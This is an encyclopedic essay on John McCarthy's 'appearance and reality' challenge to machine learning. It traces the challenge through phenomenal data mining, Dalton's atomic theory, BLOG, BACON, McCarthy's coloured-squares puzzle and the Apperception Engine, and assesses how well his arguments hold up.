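# John McCarthy's "Appearance and Reality" challenge to machine learning

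## What McCarthy claimed, and in which texts

"Appearance and reality" is a challenge that the American computer scientist John McCarthy (1927–2011) put to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data. McCarthy complained that learning programs mostly classified appearances, and he wanted programs that could infer what lay behind them. A program can learn to separate photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and still have no way to represent an animal that stays in the room after the camera turns away.

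McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence", organised the 1956 Dartmouth conference that is usually considered the start of the field, and invented the programming language Lisp. His own research programme was logical AI, in which the programmer gives a machine knowledge as sentences in mathematical logic and the machine reasons from them. It goes back to *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper he presented in 1958. By the time of his *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* (2006), this reasoning included nonmonotonic inference, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, a machine might conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw that conclusion when told the bird is a penguin.

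### The texts

The complaint is much older than the challenge. In *On sequence extrapolation as an AI problem* (1981), a note from his computer files, McCarthy objected to a view of intelligence in which a person's life is a sequence of sensory stimuli and science consists of ways to predict how the sequence continues. Programmers who held this view had written programs to continue sequences of whole numbers. He circulated the note to other researchers as *On sequence extrapolation as an AI problem* (1987), under the heading "Roofs and Boxes". His example was a billiard ball rolling without friction in a rectangular arena. The annotated list of papers on *John McCarthy's Home Page* draws the lesson that predicting the future from past experience usually involves recognising phenomena in the world, not just the sequence of inputs.

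In the later 1990s, partly with support from IBM, McCarthy applied the idea to supermarket purchases. Cash registers record baskets of goods but not who bought them. "Phenomenal data mining", as McCarthy (2000) called it, would infer the customers from the baskets. He denied that this was clustering, the standard technique of grouping similar records. If two large, identical baskets pass the till ten minutes apart, a clustering program groups them because they are alike, but two different people almost certainly bought them, since hardly anyone does the same big shop twice in ten minutes. The right grouping depends on facts about shoppers that the receipts don't record, such as that they have larders, run out of things and stick to one brand of dishwasher soap.

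McCarthy's proposed method scores every assignment of baskets to customers by how odd it would make the customers' behaviour, and looks for an assignment with a low total. Baby food in the basket of a customer who otherwise never buys any would add to the score. He proposed testing the program by removing the identities from a database that does identify customers, running the program on it, and comparing the results with the real identities. He knew of only one experimental study, by Lyons and Tseytin in 1998. *Communications of the ACM* printed the proposal as *Deep issues* (2000).

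The challenge itself dates from 1999. It was a puzzle on a web page, in which a visitor clicks on a row of coloured squares and has to say what is behind them. A draft book chapter that McCarthy typeset on 4 December 1999, *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, already refers to a page called "appearance and reality" and describes it as "not publishable on paper, because it contains an essential imbedded applet" (a small interactive program).

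A printed version followed seven years later. McCarthy gave an invited talk at the 16th International Conference on Inductive Logic Programming in Santiago de Compostela, which ran from 24 to 27 August 2006. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples and supplied background knowledge. His slides are titled *Challenges to Machine Learning*, with the subtitle "Relations between reality and appearance". The paper of the same name is on pages 2 to 9 of the proceedings, according to the contents list *16. ILP 2006* on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science. The proceedings, *Inductive Logic Programming*, edited by Muggleton, Otero and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, were published in 2007. On 31 August 2006, McCarthy spoke on the same subject to students at Imperial College London. The journalist Wendy Grossman attended and reports in her column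 *The elephant in the dark* (2006) that he described recent progress on the puzzle with two of those editors, Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero.

### Appearance, reality and the inverse problem

McCarthy used "appearance" to mean the information that comes in through a robot's sensors or a person's senses. Reality is the things and states of the world that produce this information, many of which nobody observes. He did not think one notion could replace the other. He wanted a machine to represent a man seeing a dog in terms of the man's relation to the dog, his relation to the dog's appearance, and the relation between dogs and their appearances. The distinction matters because the man may be looking at a hologram.

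Going from reality to appearance is the easier direction. Write *R* for the reality, *C* for the circumstances of observation (where the camera stands, how the light falls) and *A* for the appearance. Then

*A* = *f*(*R*, *C*),

and a programmer who knows the optics can write down *f*. Computer graphics does this, with some labour. Getting reality from appearance means running *f* backwards, and McCarthy classed this as an inverse problem: several pairs of *R* and *C* may yield the same *A*, so the answer is likely to be ambiguous. A small ball close to the camera and a large ball further off can make the same disc in the image.

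McCarthy's challenge would be hopeless if the ambiguity never went away. His 1999 chapter, *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI*, argues that it does, by comparing the robot to someone breaking a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. An English message of fewer than about 21 letters usually has several possible readings, but a longer one usually has only one, because English is redundant. McCarthy held that a robot's interactions with the world are redundant too, so a long enough record of them would fit essentially one interpretation. He called this an empirical proposition, admitted that this redundancy would be much harder to measure, and noted that many philosophers, including W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, took the opposite for granted. The analogy is imperfect because the codebreaker already knows that the message is in English and that the cipher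 swaps letters, while a robot may not know what kind of thing it is looking for.

### The argument

McCarthy started from the premise that the world exists independently of the people and machines observing it. He cited the scientific evidence that humans evolved in a world that once had no humans. He therefore found it odd to treat the world as something humans construct out of sense data, and odder still to program a robot to treat it as the robot's own construct. He remarked that "intelligent Martians" would need to know the same facts.

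He added that the senses give only partial access to this world. Which senses an animal has is an accident of evolution, and none of them directly detects the inner structure of objects. Science studies some of what the senses miss, such as the atoms that make up bodies. Much of the rest is ordinary. McCarthy listed the three-dimensional scene behind a flat image, objects hidden in boxes, people's names and what people really think.

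These claims alone do not show that a machine needs to take account of reality, since a machine that only labels its inputs might do well enough with appearances. The argument also needs a premise about action. McCarthy held that reality is more stable than appearance, and that formulas giving the effects of events are almost always about reality. If a cup is pushed ten centimetres to the left, one sentence about its position describes the effect, but the change in its image depends on the lighting, the camera angle and any objects in front of it. In the supermarket example, McCarthy likewise pointed out that a customer's diabetes lasts longer than any particular pattern of purchases from which someone might infer it, and so predicts later behaviour better.

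The claim about stability has exceptions. A milk carton looks the same full and empty, so its appearance is more stable than the reality. But predicting what will happen when someone tips the carton still requires knowing how much milk is in it. McCarthy's argument is therefore safer if it rests on the formulas for effects and treats stability as a common reason why those formulas are simple.

McCarthy therefore argued that a capable robot must infer how appearance and reality are related. He allowed that the distinction can be ignored in a few simple cases, such as a chess program that receives its moves from a keyboard. With a camera and an arm, the same program would have to work on both an abstract level of positions and moves and a concrete level where a piece has a shape, a place on the board and an orientation. He thought robots that react directly to their inputs, without memory or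 inference, would never reach human-level intelligence, because a robot must reason about too many things that it cannot fully observe. He presented this as a scientific contention that experiments could in principle overturn.

According to *The elephant in the dark*, McCarthy said in London that someone who rejects reality as a fundamental concept may still accept a "relative reality" for designing and debugging robots. His 2006 draft on philosophy shows how this would work. If a robot policeman believes that a car is doing 20 miles an hour when it is doing 75, the robot needs debugging. If someone asks a robot to pick up block B3 and it picks up another block, its term "B3" does not refer to the right thing. In both cases, a designer with some independent access to the facts compares them with what the robot believes, and needs no view about the ultimate nature of those facts. McCarthy's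 argument loses almost nothing with this weaker notion, which still provides everything he wanted from reality in the design of machines. It does assume that the designer can check the facts, which is easy with blocks and harder with what people really think.

### Was he right about machine learning in 2006?

McCarthy's argument ends with the claim that most machine learning research had concerned the classification of appearance and had not involved inferring how appearance relates to reality. He opened his slides with an apology for this claim, writing that his knowledge of the field was no more recent than Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). He exempted inductive logic programming, the field his audience worked in. He was also less critical of computer vision, because its researchers knew how hard it is to infer a scene from an image and did not generally share the view,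 common elsewhere in machine learning, that a program should solve such problems from scratch.

The claim is fair as a description of where most of the effort went. In the leading textbook tasks of the period, such as filtering spam, recognising handwritten digits and grading credit risks, a program learns to attach a label to a record. Mitchell's *Machine Learning and Data Mining*, an article for a general computing audience, described data mining as using historical data to discover regularities and improve decisions, which is close to what McCarthy said was wrong with it.

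As a statement about what the field knew how to do, it is too harsh. Speech recognition had relied for years on hidden Markov models. Such a model supposes that an unobserved state *z* changes from one moment to the next, and that each state gives rise to an observation *x* with a certain probability. For a sequence of *T* observations the model sets

P(*x*, *z*) = P(*z*₁) P(*x*₁ | *z*₁) × ∏ P(*z*ₜ | *z*ₜ₋₁) P(*x*ₜ | *z*ₜ), with the product running from *t* = 2 to *T*.

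Each factor P(*x*ₜ | *z*ₜ) gives the probability of an appearance given a hidden state, and the recogniser works backwards from the sound to the states that best explain it. This is an inverse problem in McCarthy's sense, and training algorithms could learn the probabilities from recordings. Mitchell's textbook has a section on the EM algorithm, the general method for learning when some variables are unobserved. McCarthy could have replied that such a hidden state is a thin sort of reality. The programmer fixes the number of states in advance, the basic model contains no objects, and training does not require a learned state to correspond to anything in the world.

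That reply does not rebut the paper printed directly after his own, Milch and Russell's *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*. They surveyed languages that combine logic with probability, and stressed that a program may be uncertain about more than the attributes and relations of a fixed set of objects. A year earlier, *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) had introduced a language for describing worlds in which the number of objects is unknown and two observations may or may not be of the same object.

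Ferris's *BLOG*, a class presentation on the language, gives a simple example. An urn holds an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, reports its colour with a 20 per cent chance of error, and puts it back. The problem is to infer how many balls there are and whether the same ball was drawn twice.

Two draws are enough to see how the inference goes. If the urn holds *n* balls, the same ball comes out twice with probability 1/*n*, and the two reports then disagree only if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Two different balls yield disagreeing reports half the time. So

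P(reports disagree | *n*) = 0.32/*n* + 0.5(1 − 1/*n*) = 0.5 − 0.18/*n*.

The probability that two reports disagree is 0.32 for one ball, 0.41 for two and close to 0.5 for many, so a disagreement is evidence for more balls. If the urn is known to hold two, a disagreement lowers the probability that the same ball was drawn twice from 50 per cent to 39 per cent, while agreement raises it to 58 per cent. The reports are appearances, and no single report contains the underlying facts of how many balls there are and which one was drawn each time.

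In this example, BLOG infers reality from appearance, including what objects there are, as McCarthy demanded, and the work was in print before he spoke. BLOG does not come up with the idea of a ball, which whoever writes the model supplies. But McCarthy could hardly object, since he had expected that programmers would at first build general knowledge into data-mining programs and leave the programs to infer the particular values. He thought only "very ambitious" projects might hope for programs that came up with entirely new phenomena. His charge was about right for most of machine learning but out of date for its probabilistic branch, where programs were already making the kind of inference he asked for, using concepts that people had put in.

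McCarthy thought AI might also be achieved without logic. In the draft of April 2006, after defining logical AI, he named the study and imitation of human neurophysiology as the other main approach and added, "It may also work." The remark is brief, and imitating the brain is not quite the same as training an artificial neural network on data. Still, his premises about appearance and reality concern what a robot has to find out. His list of presuppositions has a separate item saying that common sense can be expressed in logic, and someone can reject that item and keep the rest. A neural network that kept track of things absent from its inputs, and used them to explain and predict those inputs, would then be doing what he asked for, though he did not say this explicitly in the draft.

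## Atoms, and objects felt but not seen

McCarthy's main scientific example was John Dalton, the English chemist who published his atomic theory in 1808. McCarthy contrasted Dalton's work with Galileo's law of falling bodies, *s* = ½*gt*², which relates distance to time, both of which people could already measure. Dalton explained measurements by proposing atoms, which nobody had observed, and McCarthy thought this was more creative and harder to get a computer to do.

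### What BACON could find

BACON, a program written by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, had already rediscovered Galileo's law by looking for formulas in tables of numbers. Alai lists its rules in *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism* (2004). If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio and checks whether it is constant. If one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. Suppose a body falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. Distance and time rise together, so the program computes *s*/*t* and gets 4.9, 9.8 and 14.7. These also rise with time, so it divides by *t* again and gets 4.9 every time, which is Galileo's law with *g* = 9.8.

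McCarthy's contrast is a little unfair to the later versions of BACON. BACON 4 could introduce a property that was missing from its data. Given the names of some wires and batteries and the current that each pair produced, it accounted for the differences by postulating a property of the wires that a physicist would call conductance. It also computed atomic weights by looking for common divisors in the weights and volumes of combining substances. But Alai points out that it found only numbers, and that it takes someone who knows chemistry to interpret them as the weights of atoms. He compares its conductance to the old joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A later program from the same group, DALTON, worked out which atoms make up a molecule, but its programmers had built in the assumptions that molecules consist of atoms and that reactions conserve them,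 so it didn't come up with the atom either.

### Two structures for water

Dalton supposed that all atoms of an element are alike and have the same weight, and that the smallest part of a compound is a fixed combination of atoms. This explains why a compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by weight. It also suggests a way to find the relative weights of atoms from laboratory weighings, but the weighings are not enough to determine them.

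Water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. Let a hydrogen atom weigh 1. If a water molecule is H₂O and an oxygen atom weighs 16, the ratio of oxygen to hydrogen is 16 to 2, or 8 to 1. If the molecule is HO and an oxygen atom weighs 8, the ratio is again 8 to 1. In general, for a molecule with *m* hydrogen atoms and *n* oxygen atoms, an oxygen weight of

*w* = 8*m*/*n*

fits the measurement exactly. This is an inverse problem with any number of solutions.

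Dalton chose between them by simplicity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*. If chemists knew only one compound of two elements, he assumed that it had one atom of each, which makes water HO. (McCarthy's slides give H₂O as the early theory's result, but that formula was a later correction.) The rule could also fail to give an answer. Carbon and oxygen form two common gases, one with 4 grams of oxygen for every 3 of carbon and the other with 8. If oxygen weighs 16, the gases could be CO and CO₂, with carbon weighing 12, or C₂O and CO, with carbon weighing 6. Each pair has one molecule of two atoms and one of three, so neither is simpler.

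Chemists needed other kinds of evidence. In 1809 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac reported that two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen to make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro suggested in 1811 that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of particles, which would give water twice as many hydrogen atoms as oxygen atoms. But then one volume of oxygen has to supply two volumes of steam, so every oxygen particle must split in half, and Dalton's atoms could not split. The answer is that the particles of both gases are pairs of atoms:

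2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O.

This took decades to establish. Meanwhile, organic chemists were narrowing down the formulas by studying which elements could replace which. By weight alone, the simplest formula for acetic acid is CH₂O. But chlorine can replace its hydrogen in four ways, each producing a different compound, so chemists doubled the formula to C₂H₄O₂ to allow for four replacements. By about 1860 such work had produced a nearly unique set of formulas. The kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, then supported Avogadro's suggestion and led to the same formulas.

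McCarthy concluded that computers, too, must be able to propose theories adventurously and fix the inaccuracies later. Dalton's case supports this. He had the wrong formula for water, yet his theory correctly predicted that when two elements form several compounds, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in simple ratios, like the 4 and 8 grams of oxygen above. But correcting the theory took half a century and required new experiments. A program with only Dalton's weighings could not have determined whether water was HO or H₂O, however long it reasoned.

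### McCarthy's formulas for chemistry

McCarthy thought it was probably still too hard to make programs that invent the concepts of elements, atoms and molecules. So he wrote logical sentences to add these concepts to a knowledge base that lacked them, assuming that it already had the concepts of mass and a body made of parts.

In McCarthy's sentences, every body has a set of molecules. Different molecules do not overlap, and every part of the body overlaps at least one of them. The mass of a body is the sum of the masses of its molecules, and the mass of a molecule is the sum of the masses of its atoms. A molecule of water has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and a molecule of salt has one sodium atom and one chlorine atom. The atomic masses are 1 for hydrogen, 16 for oxygen, 23 for sodium and 35.5 for chlorine. Some sentences also include the situation, because chemical reactions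 change what a body is made of.

A program with these sentences can deduce that water is 16/18 oxygen by mass, or about 89 per cent. This inference goes from reality to appearance, which is the easy direction. The sentences contain no method for inferring H₂O from the 89 per cent. They are also only approximately true, because a salt crystal is a continuous lattice of charged sodium and chlorine atoms, with no separate molecules. McCarthy wanted formulas that would accept additional information about the structure of molecules, but to account for salt, a programmer would have to remove one of the sentences as well as add new ones.

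### Discovered or invented?

McCarthy held that atoms "were discovered, not invented". Dalton proposed them to explain combining weights, but James Clerk Maxwell, from 1859, and Ludwig Boltzmann used molecules to explain quite different observations, such as how gases flow, conduct heat and mix. If atoms had explained only combining weights, they might have been just a convenient way to organise those weights. McCarthy added that modern explanations of atoms do not rest on combining weights.

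The viscosity of a gas, its resistance to flow, is a good example. It arises because molecules carry momentum between layers of gas that move at different speeds. Apart from a numerical factor, the viscosity is

*η* ∝ *n m v λ*,

where *n* is the number of molecules in a unit of volume, *m* the mass of each, *v* their typical speed and *λ* the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. That distance is proportional to 1/(*nσ*), where *σ* is the target area that a molecule presents to others. The number *n* cancels, leaving *η* ∝ *mv*/*σ*. So viscosity depends on the size of the molecules but not on the density of the gas. Few people would have guessed this, and experiments confirmed it.

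In 1905 Albert Einstein applied the same theory to Brownian motion, the ceaseless jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin measured how such grains thin out with height. If *n*₀ and *n*ₕ are their concentrations at two levels a distance *h* apart, the theory gives

*N* = (*RT*/*m*′*gh*) ln(*n*₀/*n*ₕ),

where *N* is Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in about 2 grams of hydrogen gas), *R* the gas constant, *T* the temperature and *m*′ the mass of a grain less the mass of the liquid it displaces. As Perrin pointed out, someone who ignored the theory might expect all the grains to sink to the bottom, which would make *N* infinite, or to spread evenly, which would make it zero. He got about 6.8 × 10²³, close to earlier estimates and about 13 per cent above the modern value. He went on to list thirteen ways of finding *N*, from phenomena as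 different as radioactivity and the viscosity of gases, and they agreed about as well as their accuracy allowed.

Some of McCarthy's history needs correcting. He dated the first estimates of the actual masses of atoms to about 60 years after Dalton's proposal, which is fair, since Josef Loschmidt used kinetic theory to estimate the size of air molecules in 1865. He also wrote that Einstein's 1905 explanation convinced the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, the last important scientific opponent of atoms, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Perrin's experiments. McCarthy dated the first pictures of atoms to the 1990s, which is decades too late. Erwin Müller imaged individual atoms on the tip of a metal needle in 1955, and the scanning tunnelling microscope produced pictures of atoms on surfaces in the early 1980s. This error doesn't affect his argument, because scientists had accepted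 atoms long before anyone saw one.

### Prediction without hidden things

Ostwald had reasons to resist atomic theory. As early as 1815, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius pointed out that chemists could use formulas without believing in atoms. H₂O can mean just that water contains two combining weights of hydrogen to one of oxygen, and everything then testable in Dalton's chemistry followed from the measured laws of combination. Berzelius still went on to develop his own atomic theory. Ostwald took the same view of formulas and preferred thermodynamics. It assumed nothing about what matter is made of, and it could predict the direction of a chemical reaction from heat and entropy, which the atomic theories of the day could not do.

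The Austrian physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach objected to atoms on principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach*, he regarded scientific laws as efficient summaries of experience that reveal no hidden essences. McCarthy described him as unconvinced, and according to the Linda Hall Library, he denied the existence of atoms until his death in 1916. But Fischer (2010) asks whether he accepted them in the end, in *Machův atomismus, Occamova břitva a teorie fundamentálních částic a sil*.

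Machine learning has revived the dispute. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, use the term "naked predictions" for numbers that come with no account of what exists. They imagine that Newton cannot work out the law of gravitation but can train a learning algorithm on astronomical data. The algorithm might learn hundreds of pages of numerical relationships in which nobody could recognise a law, and the machine could still use them. Hooker and Hooker consider whether simplicity, efficiency or the unification of theories shows that science needs hidden entities, and find none of these arguments decisive. They allow one possible exception, systems in which a tiny change in conditions produces a different kind of behaviour, because an algorithm of limited precision might miss the change. They still defend realism, because they think understanding what the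 world is made of is valuable in itself.

That defence would not have been enough for McCarthy, who wanted robots to infer reality so that they could act well. A more practical defence is that the case for naked prediction assumes the algorithm has data on everything it will have to predict. Hooker and Hooker themselves say that without guidance about what exists, the only option is to feed in all possible data, which they consider impossible in practice. A program in 1808 that fitted every known combining weight could not have predicted the viscosity of gases or the jiggling of grains in water, because nothing in its tables connected them. Atoms underlie all three, so people who reasoned about atoms could apply what they had learned from one set of experiments to another.

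This argument works only if the hidden entities are the right ones. Simon's group also wrote a program called STAHL, which infers the components of substances from descriptions of reactions. As Alai recounts, when its input described burning in terms of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, the program inferred that charcoal contains phlogiston. Given some of Joseph Priestley's results from 1773, it had to infer that mercury was a component of mercury. In 1815 the evidence for atoms came mostly from combining weights and volumes, so caution was reasonable. By 1911 there were so many independent routes to Avogadro's number that caution was no longer reasonable. McCarthy was right that atoms were discovered, but it took a century of evidence to show it, and a program in Dalton's position could not have determined whether the atoms it inferred were real or a mistake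 like phlogiston.

### Finding a knife in a pocket

Most hidden things are much less remote than atoms. McCarthy chose touch for his first formulas about everyday appearances, which he found a little simpler than vision. In his example, someone reaches into a pocket for a Swiss army knife. Under his formula, if the fingers touch a certain side of the knife, they feel a texture he called Texture17. The program needs to know only that Texture17 differs from other textures. According to *The elephant in the dark*, McCarthy said in his London talk that people never form an image of the whole contents of a pocket, though they might form a list.

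McCarthy also described an informal experiment in which people reached into a paper bag, felt a statuette and drew it, reportedly about as well as if they could see it. He gave no measurements, so the report is weak evidence of how accurate people are. But anyone who can do this at all has worked out a shape from pressure on their fingers and then drawn how it looks without having seen it. A program that only classified patterns of pressure could not make the drawing.

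McCarthy noted that a doctor can learn about a patient's liver by pressing on the abdomen because the doctor dissected cadavers in training. An untrained person could press in the same place, feel the same resistance and learn almost nothing. In terms of the inverse problem, the doctor has seen the reality directly through dissection, and this knowledge limits what the resistance could mean.

McCarthy then asked how a machine should represent a three-dimensional object, and proposed describing it by successive approximation. The description starts with a rectangular box of a given size, then corrects the shape and adds attached parts, surfaces, internal structure, location and physical properties such as mass. He described his own knife as a box 5 centimetres long and 2 wide, with rounded ends. Its largest faces were smooth plastic, and the others were metallic, with lengthwise stripes where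 the blades lay folded.

He thought this would be enough to find the knife in his pocket and get it out, although it leaves out what the blades are like. Suppose the pocket also holds a coin, a key and a packet of chewing gum. The box rules out the coin and the key, and the metal stripes rule out the gum. If the pocket also held a second knife of the same model, the machine would need another detail, perhaps a scratch. McCarthy made a similar point about a child buying a lemon, who needs to know only enough about lemons to tell them from the other fruit in that shop.

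How much detail is enough therefore depends on the surroundings and the task. The description used to get the knife out of the pocket doesn't help in opening it. McCarthy also considered a baby and a doll of the same size. Each can be described as a box with smaller boxes attached for the head, arms and legs, and the obvious differences are in texture, movement and family relations. A robot could treat them alike when choosing a blanket of the right size, but it would need to tell them apart when clearing toys off the floor.

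## The coloured-squares puzzle and the case for built-in concepts

Someone feeling for a knife in a pocket already knows what a knife is, but a visitor to McCarthy's web puzzle starts with less help. The visitor sees 13 coloured squares, with < and > signs to click on.

### How the puzzle works

The answer is a stack of coloured strips, which McCarthy called bodies, lying over a background. His slides describe four strips. The top one is blue and 6 squares long, the next is orange and 8 long, and the bottom one is red. He called the positions a "string", but the moves are clockwise and counter-clockwise, so position 13 must be next to position 1 and the strips must be arcs of a ring.

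Each position shows the visitor the colour of the highest body in the stack at that position, or the background if no body is there. Clicking a position moves the whole of its highest body by one step, and the other bodies don't move.

McCarthy wrote these rules in logic. To shorten his notation, let top(*p*, *s*) be the highest body at position *p* in situation *s*. The rule for appearance is then

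Appearance(*p*, *s*) = Content(*q*), where *q* is the square of top(*p*, *s*) that lies at *p*.

The content of a square is a colour or, in another version of the puzzle, a letter. For a clockwise click at *p*, the new location of any square *q* is

Location(*q*, Result(ClickCW(*p*), *s*)) = CW(Location(*q*, *s*)) if *q* belongs to top(*p*, *s*), and Location(*q*, *s*) if it does not.

Here CW(*x*) is the position one step clockwise from *x*. A third formula covers counter-clockwise clicks. The last part of the click rule, about squares that don't move, is necessary even though it looks obvious, because a program that reasons in logic can conclude that something stays the same only if this follows from the sentences it has been given. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this difficulty the frame problem in 1969.

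### What a click can settle

Here is a simpler case, made up for illustration, with only a blue and an orange body. Blue shows at positions 1 to 6, orange at 7 to 11 and the background at 12 and 13. Orange may be 5 squares long and lie entirely in view, or it may be 8 long and run under blue at 4 to 6. The picture is the same either way. Now the visitor clicks on blue to move it one step counter-clockwise, which uncovers position 6. (B is blue, O is orange and a dot is background.)

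| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the click | B | B | B | B | B | B | O | O | O | O | O | · | · |
| After, if orange is 5 long | B | B | B | B | B | · | O | O | O | O | O | · | B |
| After, if orange is 8 long | B | B | B | B | B | O | O | O | O | O | O | · | B |

The picture is consistent with two different realities, and a single experiment rules out one of them. A program that learned only which picture follows a given picture and click could not predict the result here, because the same picture and click can lead to two different results.

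Thirteen stacks are possible, even if the visitor knows that there are only two bodies and that neither has gaps. If blue is on top, orange can be any length from 5 to 11. If orange is on top, blue can be any length from 6 to 11. After the click, position 6 shows background for two of the stacks, orange for six and blue for the other five.

If it shows orange, the visitor can keep clicking. With an orange strip 8 long, the second and third clicks uncover more orange at 5 and 4, and the fourth uncovers background at 3. Orange therefore runs from 4 to 11. But by then blue has moved round the ring to cover 10 and 11, so the visitor has to remember that orange was there.

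McCarthy made the blue strip 6 squares long and the orange strip 8. Blue is on top and leaves only 7 positions uncovered, so it always hides at least one orange square. No single picture shows the whole orange strip, so a visitor has to remember and combine several pictures to work out its length, which is a fact about the reality behind them.

Clicking cannot reveal every fact about the puzzle. For example, a background that is a single colour all the way round looks the same however far it has turned, so the visitor cannot tell whether it moves. This barely weakens McCarthy's view that a long enough record of interactions has essentially one interpretation, because the background's movement would never affect anything the visitor sees.

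The puzzle had a forerunner in McCarthy's billiard-ball example, which *Roofs and Boxes* (McCarthy, 1998) describes more fully. The arena contains rectangular boxes, which deflect the ball, and rectangular roofs, which hide it. Each second, an observer above records a 1 if the ball is in view and a 0 if it isn't, and has to predict the next digits. In a second version, the observer has a button that turns the ball's path by 0.01 degrees. To measure how far a box is from the edge and how far a roof overhangs it, the observer can press the button, wait a long time and look for a nearly periodic pattern in the digits. McCarthy called this method simple but tedious. Experiments are much easier to interpret in the coloured-squares puzzle because a click has an immediate effect.

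### Should a program be given "body" and "behind"?

McCarthy thought that people solve the puzzle with concepts they already have, such as solid body, behind and part. People don't seem to mind that the bodies in the puzzle have no thickness or mass. The quickest and most articulate solver he knew of was Donald Michie, a British AI researcher and former wartime codebreaker. According to *The elephant in the dark*, some listeners discussed how to build the hidden mechanism after the London talk. They pictured Meccano, while Grossman pictured cardboard circles with a fastener through the middle and couldn't see how to make an arc stop after one step.

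Many machine learning researchers wanted a program to solve the puzzle from scratch, which would require it to invent the concepts "body" and "behind". McCarthy thought it better to supply these concepts in a suitable logical form. The program would then have to infer only the particular facts: how many bodies there are, their colours and lengths, and which is higher than which.

McCarthy's main argument came from biology. He accepted that babies may learn some concepts from experience, as John Locke proposed, but thought that evolution had built many into human infants and most animals. In *Philosophical and Scientific Presuppositions of Logical AI* he cited the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke for the view that babies know innately that objects last. He added that dogs look for hidden objects and that cockroaches very likely know nothing about objects. He thought learning such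 things from sense data would be "quite hard" and concluded that programmers had better build them in.

One of Spelke's experiments closely resembles the puzzle. In 1983 she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-old infants a rod moving from side to side behind a block that covered its middle. Once the infants lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. The infants looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests that they had taken the rod to be whole. But newborns tested the same way by Alan Slater and colleagues looked longer at the whole rod. So the ability seems to develop in the first months of life, through experience or maturation, and the case for innate knowledge is less clear than McCarthy made it sound.

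The argument from evolution also partly supports the other side. McCarthy wrote that evolution had learned about lasting objects. If so, a process with no programmer can arrive at the concept, and the question is how much time and data it needs.

Learning from scratch takes a lot of resources, and researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) had tried it. In what they call predicate invention, a program learning from examples makes up a new term that is not in its data. *ILP turns 20* (Muggleton, De Raedt and colleagues, 2011) recalls great excitement about predicate invention around 1990 and much less activity afterwards. It reports general agreement that the problem is key and perhaps too hard, because a program can introduce new terms in an enormous number of ways and it is hard to tell early on which will be useful. It also describes some successes. In a European project called XPERO,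 a robot formed the notion of a movable object by experimenting with objects, and other experiments produced the notions of an obstacle and a tool.

Supplying the concepts has a different drawback, as it can give away the most interesting part of the problem. Suppose a program knows that there are four bodies of known colours, each between 1 and 12 squares long. Each body then has 12 possible lengths and 13 possible places, and the four can lie in 24 orders, which makes about 14 billion stacks. A computer can search these, especially as each click rules out a large share of them. In *Roofs and Boxes*, McCarthy conceded the point for the billiard ball. He wrote that an observer who knows about roofs and boxes will succeed with enough data and computation, but that thinking of them in the first place is a problem of "scientific creativity", which he had admired in Dalton.

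The concepts are also hard to write down correctly. In one of McCarthy's sample formulas, a body behind an opaque body is not visible. But orange is behind blue and still shows at several positions, so the formula needs a clause about partly covered bodies. McCarthy warned that his samples might not be general enough for a store of common-sense knowledge, and that formal concepts tend to work only in a limited range of contexts. Muggleton and colleagues recommend using background knowledge liberally, but admit that their programs' results depend heavily on having enough of the right kind. They also ask how anyone can know how much is enough.

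Whether a program needs a built-in concept of a solid body depends largely on how much data it gets. A person with one puzzle and a few dozen clicks cannot discover the concept from them and must already have it, but a program that could practise on millions of puzzles might learn it. McCarthy's advice to build in such concepts is therefore sound for a program with little experience, but his puzzle doesn't show that they can't be learned.

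McCarthy credited Stephen Muggleton and Ramon Otero with improving his ideas about what knowledge to give the program. They were well suited to the task because both had worked on learning the effects of actions, which most inductive logic programming left out. But neither his slides nor Grossman's report of their progress describes a program that solved the puzzle, and dblp's *ILP 2006* lists McCarthy as the only author of the published paper. The evidence shows that they worked on the puzzle with him, but not that they solved it with a program.

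### The Apperception Engine

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) cites McCarthy's paper for the view that some sequences of sensor readings make sense only if one supposes objects that the sensors don't show. Its program, the Apperception Engine, takes a short record of readings and looks for a theory that would produce it. A theory consists of objects and their properties, the facts that hold at the start, rules for what happens next, and constraints that specify which facts exclude one another.

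In one of their examples, two sensors, *a* and *b*, are each on or off. Some readings are missing, but the rest fit a three-step cycle: *a* is off, then *b* is off, then both are on. The engine found two explanations. One gives each sensor a hidden internal state that changes from step to step. The other adds an unobserved third sensor and arranges all three in a circle. Exactly one sensor is off at each step, and the off state moves around the circle, so the unobserved sensor is off when *a* and *b* are both on.

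The engine ranks shorter theories higher. It measures a theory's length as the number of basic statements in its rules plus the number of facts it assumes at the start. Both explanations of the two sensors have a length of 15, and they predict the same readings for ever, although only one of them contains an extra object. Choosing the simpler theory therefore doesn't work here, just as it didn't work for Dalton with the two gases of carbon and oxygen.

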